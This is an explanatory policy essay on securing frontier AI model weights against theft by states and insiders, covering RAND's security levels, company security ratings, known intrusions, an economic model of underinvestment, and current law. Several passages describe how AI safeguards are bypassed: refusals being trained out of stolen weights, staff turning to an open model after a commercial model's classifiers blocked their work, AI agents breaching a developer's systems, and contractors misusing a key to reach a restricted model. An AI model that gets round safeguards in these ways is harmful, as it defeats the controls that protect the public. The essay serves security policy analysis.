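# Government threat intelligence and security obligations for AI developers that hold frontier model weights

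## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and how security is graded

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are stored as very large files of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions. Their final values determine what the model can do, from writing software to solving problems in chemistry. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, build models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of them are American, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to steal them. Governments have therefore taken an interest in how well these companies protect their files, a matter they would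 normally leave to a company's own security staff.

### What a thief gains and what a thief still lacks

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Sella Nevo and five co-authors at the American research organisation RAND (2024). The study concentrates on the weights, rather than training data or program code, because they combine all the expensive ingredients of a model. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years. RAND cites cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs have since grown, and in December 2026 the Greek newspaper Proto Thema put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for this development, and RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per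 thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words.

A thief also escapes the controls that a developer applies to paying customers, who normally reach a frontier model over the internet. The developer can screen those customers' requests, keep records and close accounts. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable is the public version and runs behind a broader set of classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, while Mythos is available only to invited organisations. Someone who copied Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos. Developers do train some refusals into the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can train them out again.

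According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file still needs two things: computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. The amount of computing power depends on the purpose. An intelligence service that wants help with hacking can manage with far fewer machines than a company that serves millions of customers. Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, because its description is short enough for an engineer to memorise, many employees have to know it, and a capable thief might work it out from the weights.

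A developer's staff and later models are harder to steal than its current weights. A stolen model stays as it was when it was stolen, while the developer goes on to train the next one. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the gap between leading American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If that is right, one theft could close the gap, but the advantage would fade over about the same period unless the thief stole a newer model or used the stolen model to build a better one. The second possibility is plausible enough to consider, because the thief could generate unlimited training material from the stolen model and use the model itself for AI research.

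Frontier weights take up terabytes of storage, so stealing a copy creates a large and unusual flow of data that a watchful company can notice or slow down. But the weights are in constant use on machines that answer customers over the internet, so the company cannot simply keep them offline. It also cannot recover them once they are out. For the same reason, RAND leaves out models that a developer has released openly, since guarding the developer's copy would not stop anyone from getting the weights elsewhere.

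Stealing weights also differs from distillation, which is training one model on another model's answers. RAND lists distillation as one way an attacker might mimic a model, but it needs no break-in and produces an imitation that is often weaker than the original. Accusations that foreign companies have distilled American models are therefore not evidence that anyone has taken the weights. According to CyberScoop, distillation is one of the seven areas of misuse covered by Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026).

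### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 people: security staff and other senior employees at frontier developers, officials from national security agencies, industry specialists, independent AI experts, and two experts on insider threats, the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks. From these interviews and published cases, it listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They range from everyday trickery to military seizure of a site, and fall into nine categories. Four involve ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a less protected copy. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI software. The other four are eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and corrupting or coercing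 people.

The breadth of the list matters more than any single item because each category can offer an independent path to the weights. Heavy spending on software security does little to stop an attacker who bribes an employee. The experts judged that eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for states, so a firm that has worried only about criminals may never have considered them.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defined five security levels to match. A system reaches a level when it can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker and all weaker ones.

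| Security level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
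| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND's benchmarks include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. According to figures RAND collected on the scale of state hacking, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Attackers with fewer resources have stolen secrets from well-defended institutions, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

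In its announcement of the study, RAND (2024) gave an example of how much the class of attacker matters. An amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software a model runs on, while the figure for the best-resourced states is above 80 percent.

These numbers are rounded expert judgments, which RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not measurements. They refer to an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they are not estimates for OpenAI or Google. An attack counts as a success if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, and several more steps may remain before anyone has a copy. But each figure describes a single operation, so a low score is less reassuring for a target that attracts many attackers. If five amateurs tried independently, each with a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would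 be about two in three.

The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, disagreed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the levels above that, where the stakes are highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Evidence has not settled the question because, according to many of the national security experts RAND consulted, the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any estimate based on published cases will therefore be too low.

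RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. It also declines to say which level a given model needs. The levels themselves are ambiguous because each has both a definition, which is a result (this class of attacker will probably fail), and a benchmark, which is a list of minimum measures. A company could implement every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang, or it could stop such gangs by other means. Anyone reading that a company "is at SL3" therefore needs to know which of the two is meant and who made the assessment.

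### Where the companies stand

The most recent public assessment comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said in an account carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She considers that well below what a company needs against a state such as China.

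Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. According to Proto Thema, Anthropic said that defence against advanced state-backed threats needs more investment and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and pointed to multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. The report came out two days after the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant, though not immediate, threat to encryption. The ability to find such weaknesses makes a model more valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

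Anonymous sources alone would be weak support for the rating, but Anthropic's own publications are consistent with it. The company released its second risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to rud.is's summary, the appendix on weight security describes protections designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the standard needed to stop those two groups.

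The company had drawn the boundary more exactly six months earlier. In its risk report of February 2026 Anthropic excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. A footnote defines that last group as people who have persistent access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time. This is a wide definition. It takes in everyone whose job involves those systems, whatever their skill as a spy. RAND, by contrast, put insider threats squarely within SL3. A company that meets its own standard while setting such employees aside would fall a little short of RAND's third level, which is where the Financial Times's sources placed it. (Anthropic's name for its standard, ASL-3, invites confusion with SL3, but the two scales are separate.)

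Some critics doubt that Anthropic stops even the attackers it claims to stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promises to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that, read literally, this includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic serves its models through the cloud platforms of all three, so a determined attacker inside one of them would start much closer to the weights than an ordinary industrial spy could. No published evidence suggests that any of the three has tried. Because "corporate espionage" covers opponents of very unequal strength, a promise to stop all of them is hard to keep.

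Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive parts of its network, so that copying several terabytes takes a long time and shows up on monitors. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, staff devices run only software approved in advance, and users of the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The August report lists ten such controls, according to rud.is, but Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them and did not identify the six. The redactions may be sensible, since caveats about weak points would help an attacker, but they also mean that an outsider cannot judge from the list how well the controls work.

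Anthropic expects securing model weights to become harder, for three reasons that rud.is sets out. First, the company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose own security varies, which gives attackers more to target. Second, AI capability, which attackers can also use, improves faster than defences mature. Third, stricter customer checks and obstacles to distillation are closing off the legitimate and semi-legitimate ways of extracting value from a model, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. The third reason is the least obvious and, I think, the most useful to a policymaker, because it means that progress on one kind of leak can add pressure on another.

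The last of these is the least obvious but perhaps the most useful to policymakers, because progress against one kind of leak can add pressure on another.

Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the safeguards around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

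### Thefts, leaks and attempts on record

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both developers had already given the files to outsiders, so these cases are little help in judging how well a company that keeps its weights in-house would resist a spy.

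In the best-known proved case of espionage at a frontier developer, Google engineer Linwei Ding took confidential material about the company's AI chips, not model weights, for the benefit of a Chinese start-up. The case was still an allegation when the Russian technology site Ferra.ru mentioned it in *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ* in 2024. The US Department of Justice announced in January 2026 that a federal jury had convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had legitimate access, which fits the concern about insiders that RAND's experts shared.

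OpenAI suffered a smaller loss in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In October 2026 police arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an OpenAI executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached the weights.

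The two known intrusions at Anthropic in 2026 also stopped short of the weights. In one, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral sent AI agents into the company's business systems through third-party software. eSecurity Planet, in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), reported that they got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules under which it invites outsiders to look for flaws. Cathedral said that it had followed research standards. The episode is best read as a test that Anthropic had not agreed to. It shows that a small team could enter the company's business systems, but not whether the same team could have gone further.

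The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the other intrusion, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. For roughly two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the intrusion from an outside tip in April 2026 and ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes by revoking the key. Revoking a key would not stop someone who had stolen the weights from running the model.

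Public evidence about foreign states consists mostly of informed suspicion. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, judged it very likely that Chinese intelligence services were targeting American AI laboratories, a reasonable inference from China's long record of stealing intellectual property. None of the incidents above is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a state, and the Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*, points out that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. It is debatable how reassuring this is, since RAND notes that advanced intruders often stay undetected for years, and a service that had copied weights would have every reason to keep quiet.

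### Two separate questions for governments

A company cannot learn from sources like these whether a foreign intelligence service is after its weights, but an intelligence agency may know more. Whether the agency should share what it knows with the company is a separate question from whether the state should require the company to protect its weights to a set standard. Gupta quotes a former official on each. Rosen argued that the companies need more support from the government, including classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

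A government can share threat intelligence with AI developers or impose security obligations on them without doing both. It can warn a developer that a particular group is trying to recruit its engineers, and leave the response entirely to the developer. It can also write and enforce a standard that reflects what its agencies know without disclosing the intelligence behind it. Sharing intelligence puts the government's secrets and sources at risk, while obligations require the company to spend money and time and give up some freedom of action.

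## Whether developers have enough reason to protect weights on their own

A developer has an obvious reason to guard its weights without any law, since a thief would be taking a product that cost billions to make. The case for government action grants this but holds that the reason is too weak, because much of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Economists call such damage an externality, a cost that someone's decision imposes on people who had no part in it, like smoke from a factory. The argument runs in four steps:

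1. The theft of frontier weights would harm outsiders as well as the developer.
2. When a developer decides what to spend on security, it counts only its own loss.
3. A developer that slows down for security alone loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. Developers therefore spend less on security than the public needs.

### How much harm a theft would add

The harm a thief does with an unscreened model could fall mostly on people who have never dealt with the developer. In July 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a pandemic-grade virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. He was writing about openly released models, but the point also applies to stolen ones, because in both cases the developer has lost control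 of the weights. His main concern, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression.

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a serious safety incident at any frontier company could hurt the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

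Sceptics answer that much of this harm could happen without a theft, because an adversary can also download an open model, copy a closed one by training on its answers, or learn the ideas behind it. Only the harm that a theft adds should count towards the argument.

Open models are already good enough for serious security work. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, a commercial model's safeguards blocked the work, so staff switched to GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.AI). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Hindustan Times, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. If a downloadable model will match a stolen one within a year, the theft gives the thief an advantage for at most a year.

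But a year is long enough to do lasting damage. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model to break into foreign networks can keep that access after the model is out of date. Comparisons like Stanford's also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they can miss models too risky to release, which an attacker would especially want. Anthropic, for example, has held back the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

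Distillation is a more serious substitute for theft. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies judged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and had saved them a good deal of time and money. Moonshot, for instance, took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

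The advisory discloses little of the evidence behind its accusation, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025. This error does not invalidate the broad finding. Amodei describes the same practice, though he has an interest in the matter because distillation harms the company he runs.

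If the agencies are right, a Chinese developer can get much of what it wants by posing as a customer. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Developers can also detect and resist distillation. The signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies suggest that developers check identities more strictly, alter the answers that suspects receive or quietly route them to a weaker model. None of these measures works against someone who has the weights. Distillation is also impossible if a company keeps a model to itself, but the model's weights are still on a server that someone might break into.

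Research ideas may be worth more than any single set of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Across the language models it cites, from 2012 to 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals weights has a working model at once, while someone who steals a training method must still train a model but can use the method on every later one too. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. A company that had obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have had an advantage in successive generations of models.

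Ideas are also harder to contain than weights. A thief has to move terabytes of weights over a network or on a disk, but an important idea may fit into a few sentences, and RAND's experts said that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Protecting ideas well means restricting researchers' travel and conversation. A strict rule on weights might therefore push a foreign intelligence service towards recruiting researchers, which would reduce the rule's benefit to the public.

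Stolen ideas cannot fully replace stolen weights, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Stolen weights give the thief the results of computing that somebody else has already paid for. They are therefore most valuable to an adversary that is short of chips, as Amodei says China is, or to a smaller state or criminal group that could never train such a model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to develop them, and RAND treats securing weights as the foundation for protecting ideas.

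These objections weaken the claim about harm to outsiders but don't refute it. A theft would save a well-resourced state some months and give a weaker thief a capability it would otherwise have had to wait for. Any figure for the resulting harm is a guess, and the rest of the argument depends on that guess.

### What a company leaves out of its accounts

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a simple model of security investment in 2002 that shows how outside harm enters the calculation. A company spends an amount z on security. If it spends nothing, the probability of a breach is v. Each further dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before. One version of the model gives the probability of a breach as

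v / (az + 1)

where a measures how well the spending works. If a breach would cost L, the company wants to minimise the sum of its spending and its expected loss:

z + vL / (az + 1)

The sum is lowest at the point where another dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. To find that point, set the derivative with respect to z to zero:

1 − avL / (az + 1)² = 0

This gives az + 1 = √(avL), so z = (√(avL) − 1) / a. If avL is less than 1, the best choice is to spend nothing.

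As an illustration with hypothetical figures, let v be 0.4 and a be 1 per billion dollars, so that the first billion spent halves the risk. For a developer that would itself lose $10 billion, √(0.4 × 10) = 2, so it minimizes its total cost by spending $1 billion, which leaves a 20 percent risk. Its spending and expected loss then add up to $3 billion.

Suppose now that a theft would cost $90 billion in total, of which $80 billion falls on outsiders. The square root becomes √(0.4 × 90) = 6, so the best spending for society is $5 billion, which lowers the risk to about 7 percent. The additional $4 billion is well worth it, because it cuts the total expected harm from $18 billion to $6 billion. But it cuts the developer's own expected loss by only $1.3 billion, so a developer that counts only its own losses does best to stop at $1 billion.

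The next table varies only the outside harm. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last column shows how much society would save if the developer spent the best amount instead of the $1 billion it would choose.

| Outside harm | Total harm | Best spending | Remaining risk | Saving to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.2 | 18% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 30 | 2.5 | 12% | 1.1 |
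| 80 | 90 | 5.0 | 7% | 8.0 |

If outside harm is small, there is almost no case for a mandate. At $2 billion of outside harm, perfect regulation would save society less than $20 million, and running the regulator could easily cost that much. But the harm does not have to reach $80 billion to justify a mandate. If open models, distillation and leaked ideas removed three quarters of that amount, the best level of spending would still be two and a half times what the developer chooses.

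The largest developers have only recently become able to afford sums of this size. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and $5 billion would have been about 40 percent of that. In the third quarter of 2026, the company earned $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

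Some real companies give more weight to outsiders' losses than the one in the model does. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, though nobody required it to. Amodei has said they add up to close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, according to the Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). Anthropic's founders also hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders cannot easily stop them from spending money on the public's behalf. Such goodwill narrows the gap between what a developer spends and what would be best, but does not close it. In the example, a developer that gave outsiders' losses a quarter of the weight of its own would act as if the total harm were $30 billion, and would spend $2.5 billion when the best amount was $5 billion.

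Customers might supply the missing incentive, but they have less reason to reward a developer for protecting its weights than for protecting their own data, because the service would work just as well after the weights were stolen. They also have little means of judging how well the weights are protected. Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'* reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it expected the market to reward reliable and secure AI, but also called the returns on its safety investments unclear.

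The courts are another possible corrective, since a developer that expected to pay for outsiders' losses would take those losses into account. To win damages, however, the victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, identify the developer and prove that the developer had been careless. An intelligence service would try to leave no such evidence. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei says that companies should answer for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that he does not think liability alone is enough.

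### Competition and Anthropic's six-week delay

Security also slows development. Engineers who rebuild a network are not improving the next model, and researchers on isolated machines work more slowly. In a close race, the developer may lose more money from the delay than it spends on equipment. Suppose, in the example, that each dollar spent on security also loses the developer a dollar's worth of customers and recruits to a faster rival. The developer would then do best to spend about $0.4 billion instead of $1 billion, and the risk would rise from 20 to 28 percent. Much of this added loss is not a loss to society, because the rival gains what the developer loses. A rule that bound all the rivals equally would remove much of this extra cost.

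A race also gives the leading developer a reason to protect its weights, because a theft could wipe out its lead. How strong that reason is depends on who the thief is. A Chinese intelligence service that stole Anthropic's weights would be very unlikely to pass them to OpenAI, so all the American developers would lose ground to Chinese ones together. But when Anthropic pauses for security, it alone loses ground to OpenAI and Google. A developer therefore worries most about the American rival a few months behind it, and pausing to improve security helps that rival catch up.

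Anthropic's decision to delay training its next frontier model, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, is a partial test. Besides building the restricted clusters and fixing the 18,000 security issues, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It is replacing outside software with its own and plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its methods as well as its weights. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which the company may extend if it is disappointed with its progress by January.

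Opponents of a mandate can point out that no law required what Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The essay also argues that good practice spreads without compulsion. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Investors did not seem to mind the training delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

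The share price is weak evidence, though. Index funds had to buy the stock because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. The delay was also not news to investors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic had disclosed it in the October prospectus for its share sale as a step to protect weights and intellectual property, and had warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

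Supporters of a mandate can quote Amodei too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also used the phrase "costly delays", though Scripps News applies it to models whose launch Anthropic had held back, not just to the training delay. He asked Congress for binding rules and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

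Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to proceed. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the request for a law, arguing that heavy regulation would protect large companies from newcomers who could not afford to comply. This is a reason to discount Amodei's claim that a law is necessary, and to write any such law carefully, but it has no bearing on whether a theft would hurt outsiders.

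Even on the most generous reading, the delay shows only what one company did once. Anthropic was unusually well placed to delay, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and founders who control the vote. It has also become less willing to bind itself in advance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, includes a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin. One is that the latest version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop regardless of what others do. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way and concludes that, beyond hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does.

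A common rule would help most among American rivals and least against Chinese ones, whom it would not bind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that distinguishes these two situations. In the first, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Competition among American developers resembles this situation, and an enforceable rule solves it. In the second, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. A security mandate that slowed every American developer by six weeks would use up a noticeable part of their lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months. But the lead is worth little if the follower can steal the weights, so some delay for security may preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

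### From weak incentives to too little security

Neither weak incentives nor the security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic prove that developers spend too little on protection. Both companies are reportedly rated at or just below SL3, which is lower than the level needed to stop spy agencies, so a state could probably get in. But more security is worth buying only if it prevents more harm than it costs. In the example, society accepts a 7 percent risk of losing $90 billion because another billion dollars of security would reduce expected harm by less than a billion dollars.

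More spending might also do little to reduce the risk. If a billion dollars cut the risk only from 40 percent to 39 percent, the best choice would be to spend nothing more, even with $90 billion at stake. Some experts RAND consulted believed that no private system could seriously hinder the strongest states. If they are right, requiring developers to spend more against those attackers would waste money that the government could use better itself. RAND's other experts thought that the measures for SL3 would already stop everyone, so they would expect high returns from spending up to that level and none beyond it. The argument for a mandate is strongest if the truth lies between these two views.

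Better tools could reduce the problem without any law. According to Mathur, Amodei said the 18,000 issues were typical of what AI-driven searches for flaws were finding across the industry. If AI doubled the effect of each dollar in the example, the developer would spend slightly less, about $0.9 billion, and its risk would fall from 20 to 14 percent. But attackers also have AI and could raise the starting risk again. The count of 18,000 is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many of the flaws could have brought an attacker close to the weights.

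The example so far assumes that the developer knows its own risk, but a company that has never seen the intelligence on its attackers may well misjudge it. Suppose the company believes that its starting risk is 10 percent when it is really 40. It calculates that the first dollar of extra security only just pays for itself, so it spends nothing, and the real risk stays at 40 percent. A credible warning from an intelligence agency would correct the belief and lead the company to spend $1 billion. The company would still not spend the other $4 billion, because even with full information it has no reason to spend that much to prevent losses that fall on other people.

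## What the law already requires of AI developers

A legal duty could give a developer the reason to spend more on security that it lacks on its own. Campaigners for such a duty often argue that AI developers have none today. That is nearly right for American law and wrong for European law. Much of the disagreement comes from running five things together:

- A voluntary promise is a company's own statement of what it will do. Breaking it costs the company some reputation.
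- A duty to publish obliges a company to describe its practices, whether they are good or bad.
- A duty to report obliges it to tell a government, or the public, about certain facts or events.
- A contractual duty binds a company because a customer insisted on it, and lapses when the contract does.
- A duty to reach a security standard obliges a company to protect its weights to some level, whatever it has promised and whoever its customers are.

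| Instrument | Kind of commitment | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Duty to report | Developers of the largest models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export control on weights (January 2025) | Security standard, of a narrow kind | Companies sending closed weights abroad | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Voluntary promise | Developers that choose to join | In force |
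| US security memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Voluntary promise | Federal agencies, and companies that choose to work with them | In force |
| US Commerce Department directive (June 2026) | Security standard, of a narrow kind | Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| US defence authorization act, section 1513 | Contractual duty | Suppliers of AI to the Pentagon | Law, but depends on a procurement rule |
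| The same act, section 6601 | Voluntary promise (companies may follow the guidance) | The National Security Agency, which must write it | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Duty to publish | Large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty to publish | Large frontier developers | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Security standard | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
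| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary promise | Companies that signed it | In force |
| US trade-secret law | Security standard, as a condition for suing | Anyone who owns a secret | In force |
| US consumer protection law | Security standard, untested for weights | Most companies | In force |
| US securities rules | Duty to report | Listed companies | In force; new to Anthropic |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Voluntary promise | The company that wrote it | Companies revise them often |

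Export controls fit this scheme least well because they regulate who may receive a technology rather than how well its owner guards it. The closest category is a security standard, since export controls bind a company and specify people it must deny access to.

### Two federal rules that no longer apply

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closest to giving the federal government regular information about how companies protect their weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that state laws later adopted. Developers of these models had to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and what physical and digital protections they had in place, but they did not have to improve those protections. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule that would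 have made the reports routine.

That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that explicitly covered model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, though companies from the US and close allies could have used an exception if they met security conditions. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with it. Even in force, the rule would have done little about theft, because it restricted what companies send abroad, and a developer whose weights a hacker copies has not ordinarily sent them anywhere.

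### Three federal measures in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites developers to show new models to the government early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Trusted partners usually get a model before the public does, so this access can start earlier than the 30 days before release that news reports often describe. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit.

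Much of the order concerns the cyber defence of government systems and critical infrastructure. In the part on frontier models, cybersecurity and insider risk appear only as conditions on the government's access to a developer's model. The order sets no requirements for the developer's own network. The terms worked out since then may go further, but outsiders cannot check. Semafor reported in August that the White House does not plan to release details of the framework it discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

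All the major American developers also have separate, voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The reviews examine what a model can do and how easily someone can get round its safeguards. Despite the word "security" in the title, they don't cover how developers protect model weights, so a model could pass even if its weights were on a badly protected server.

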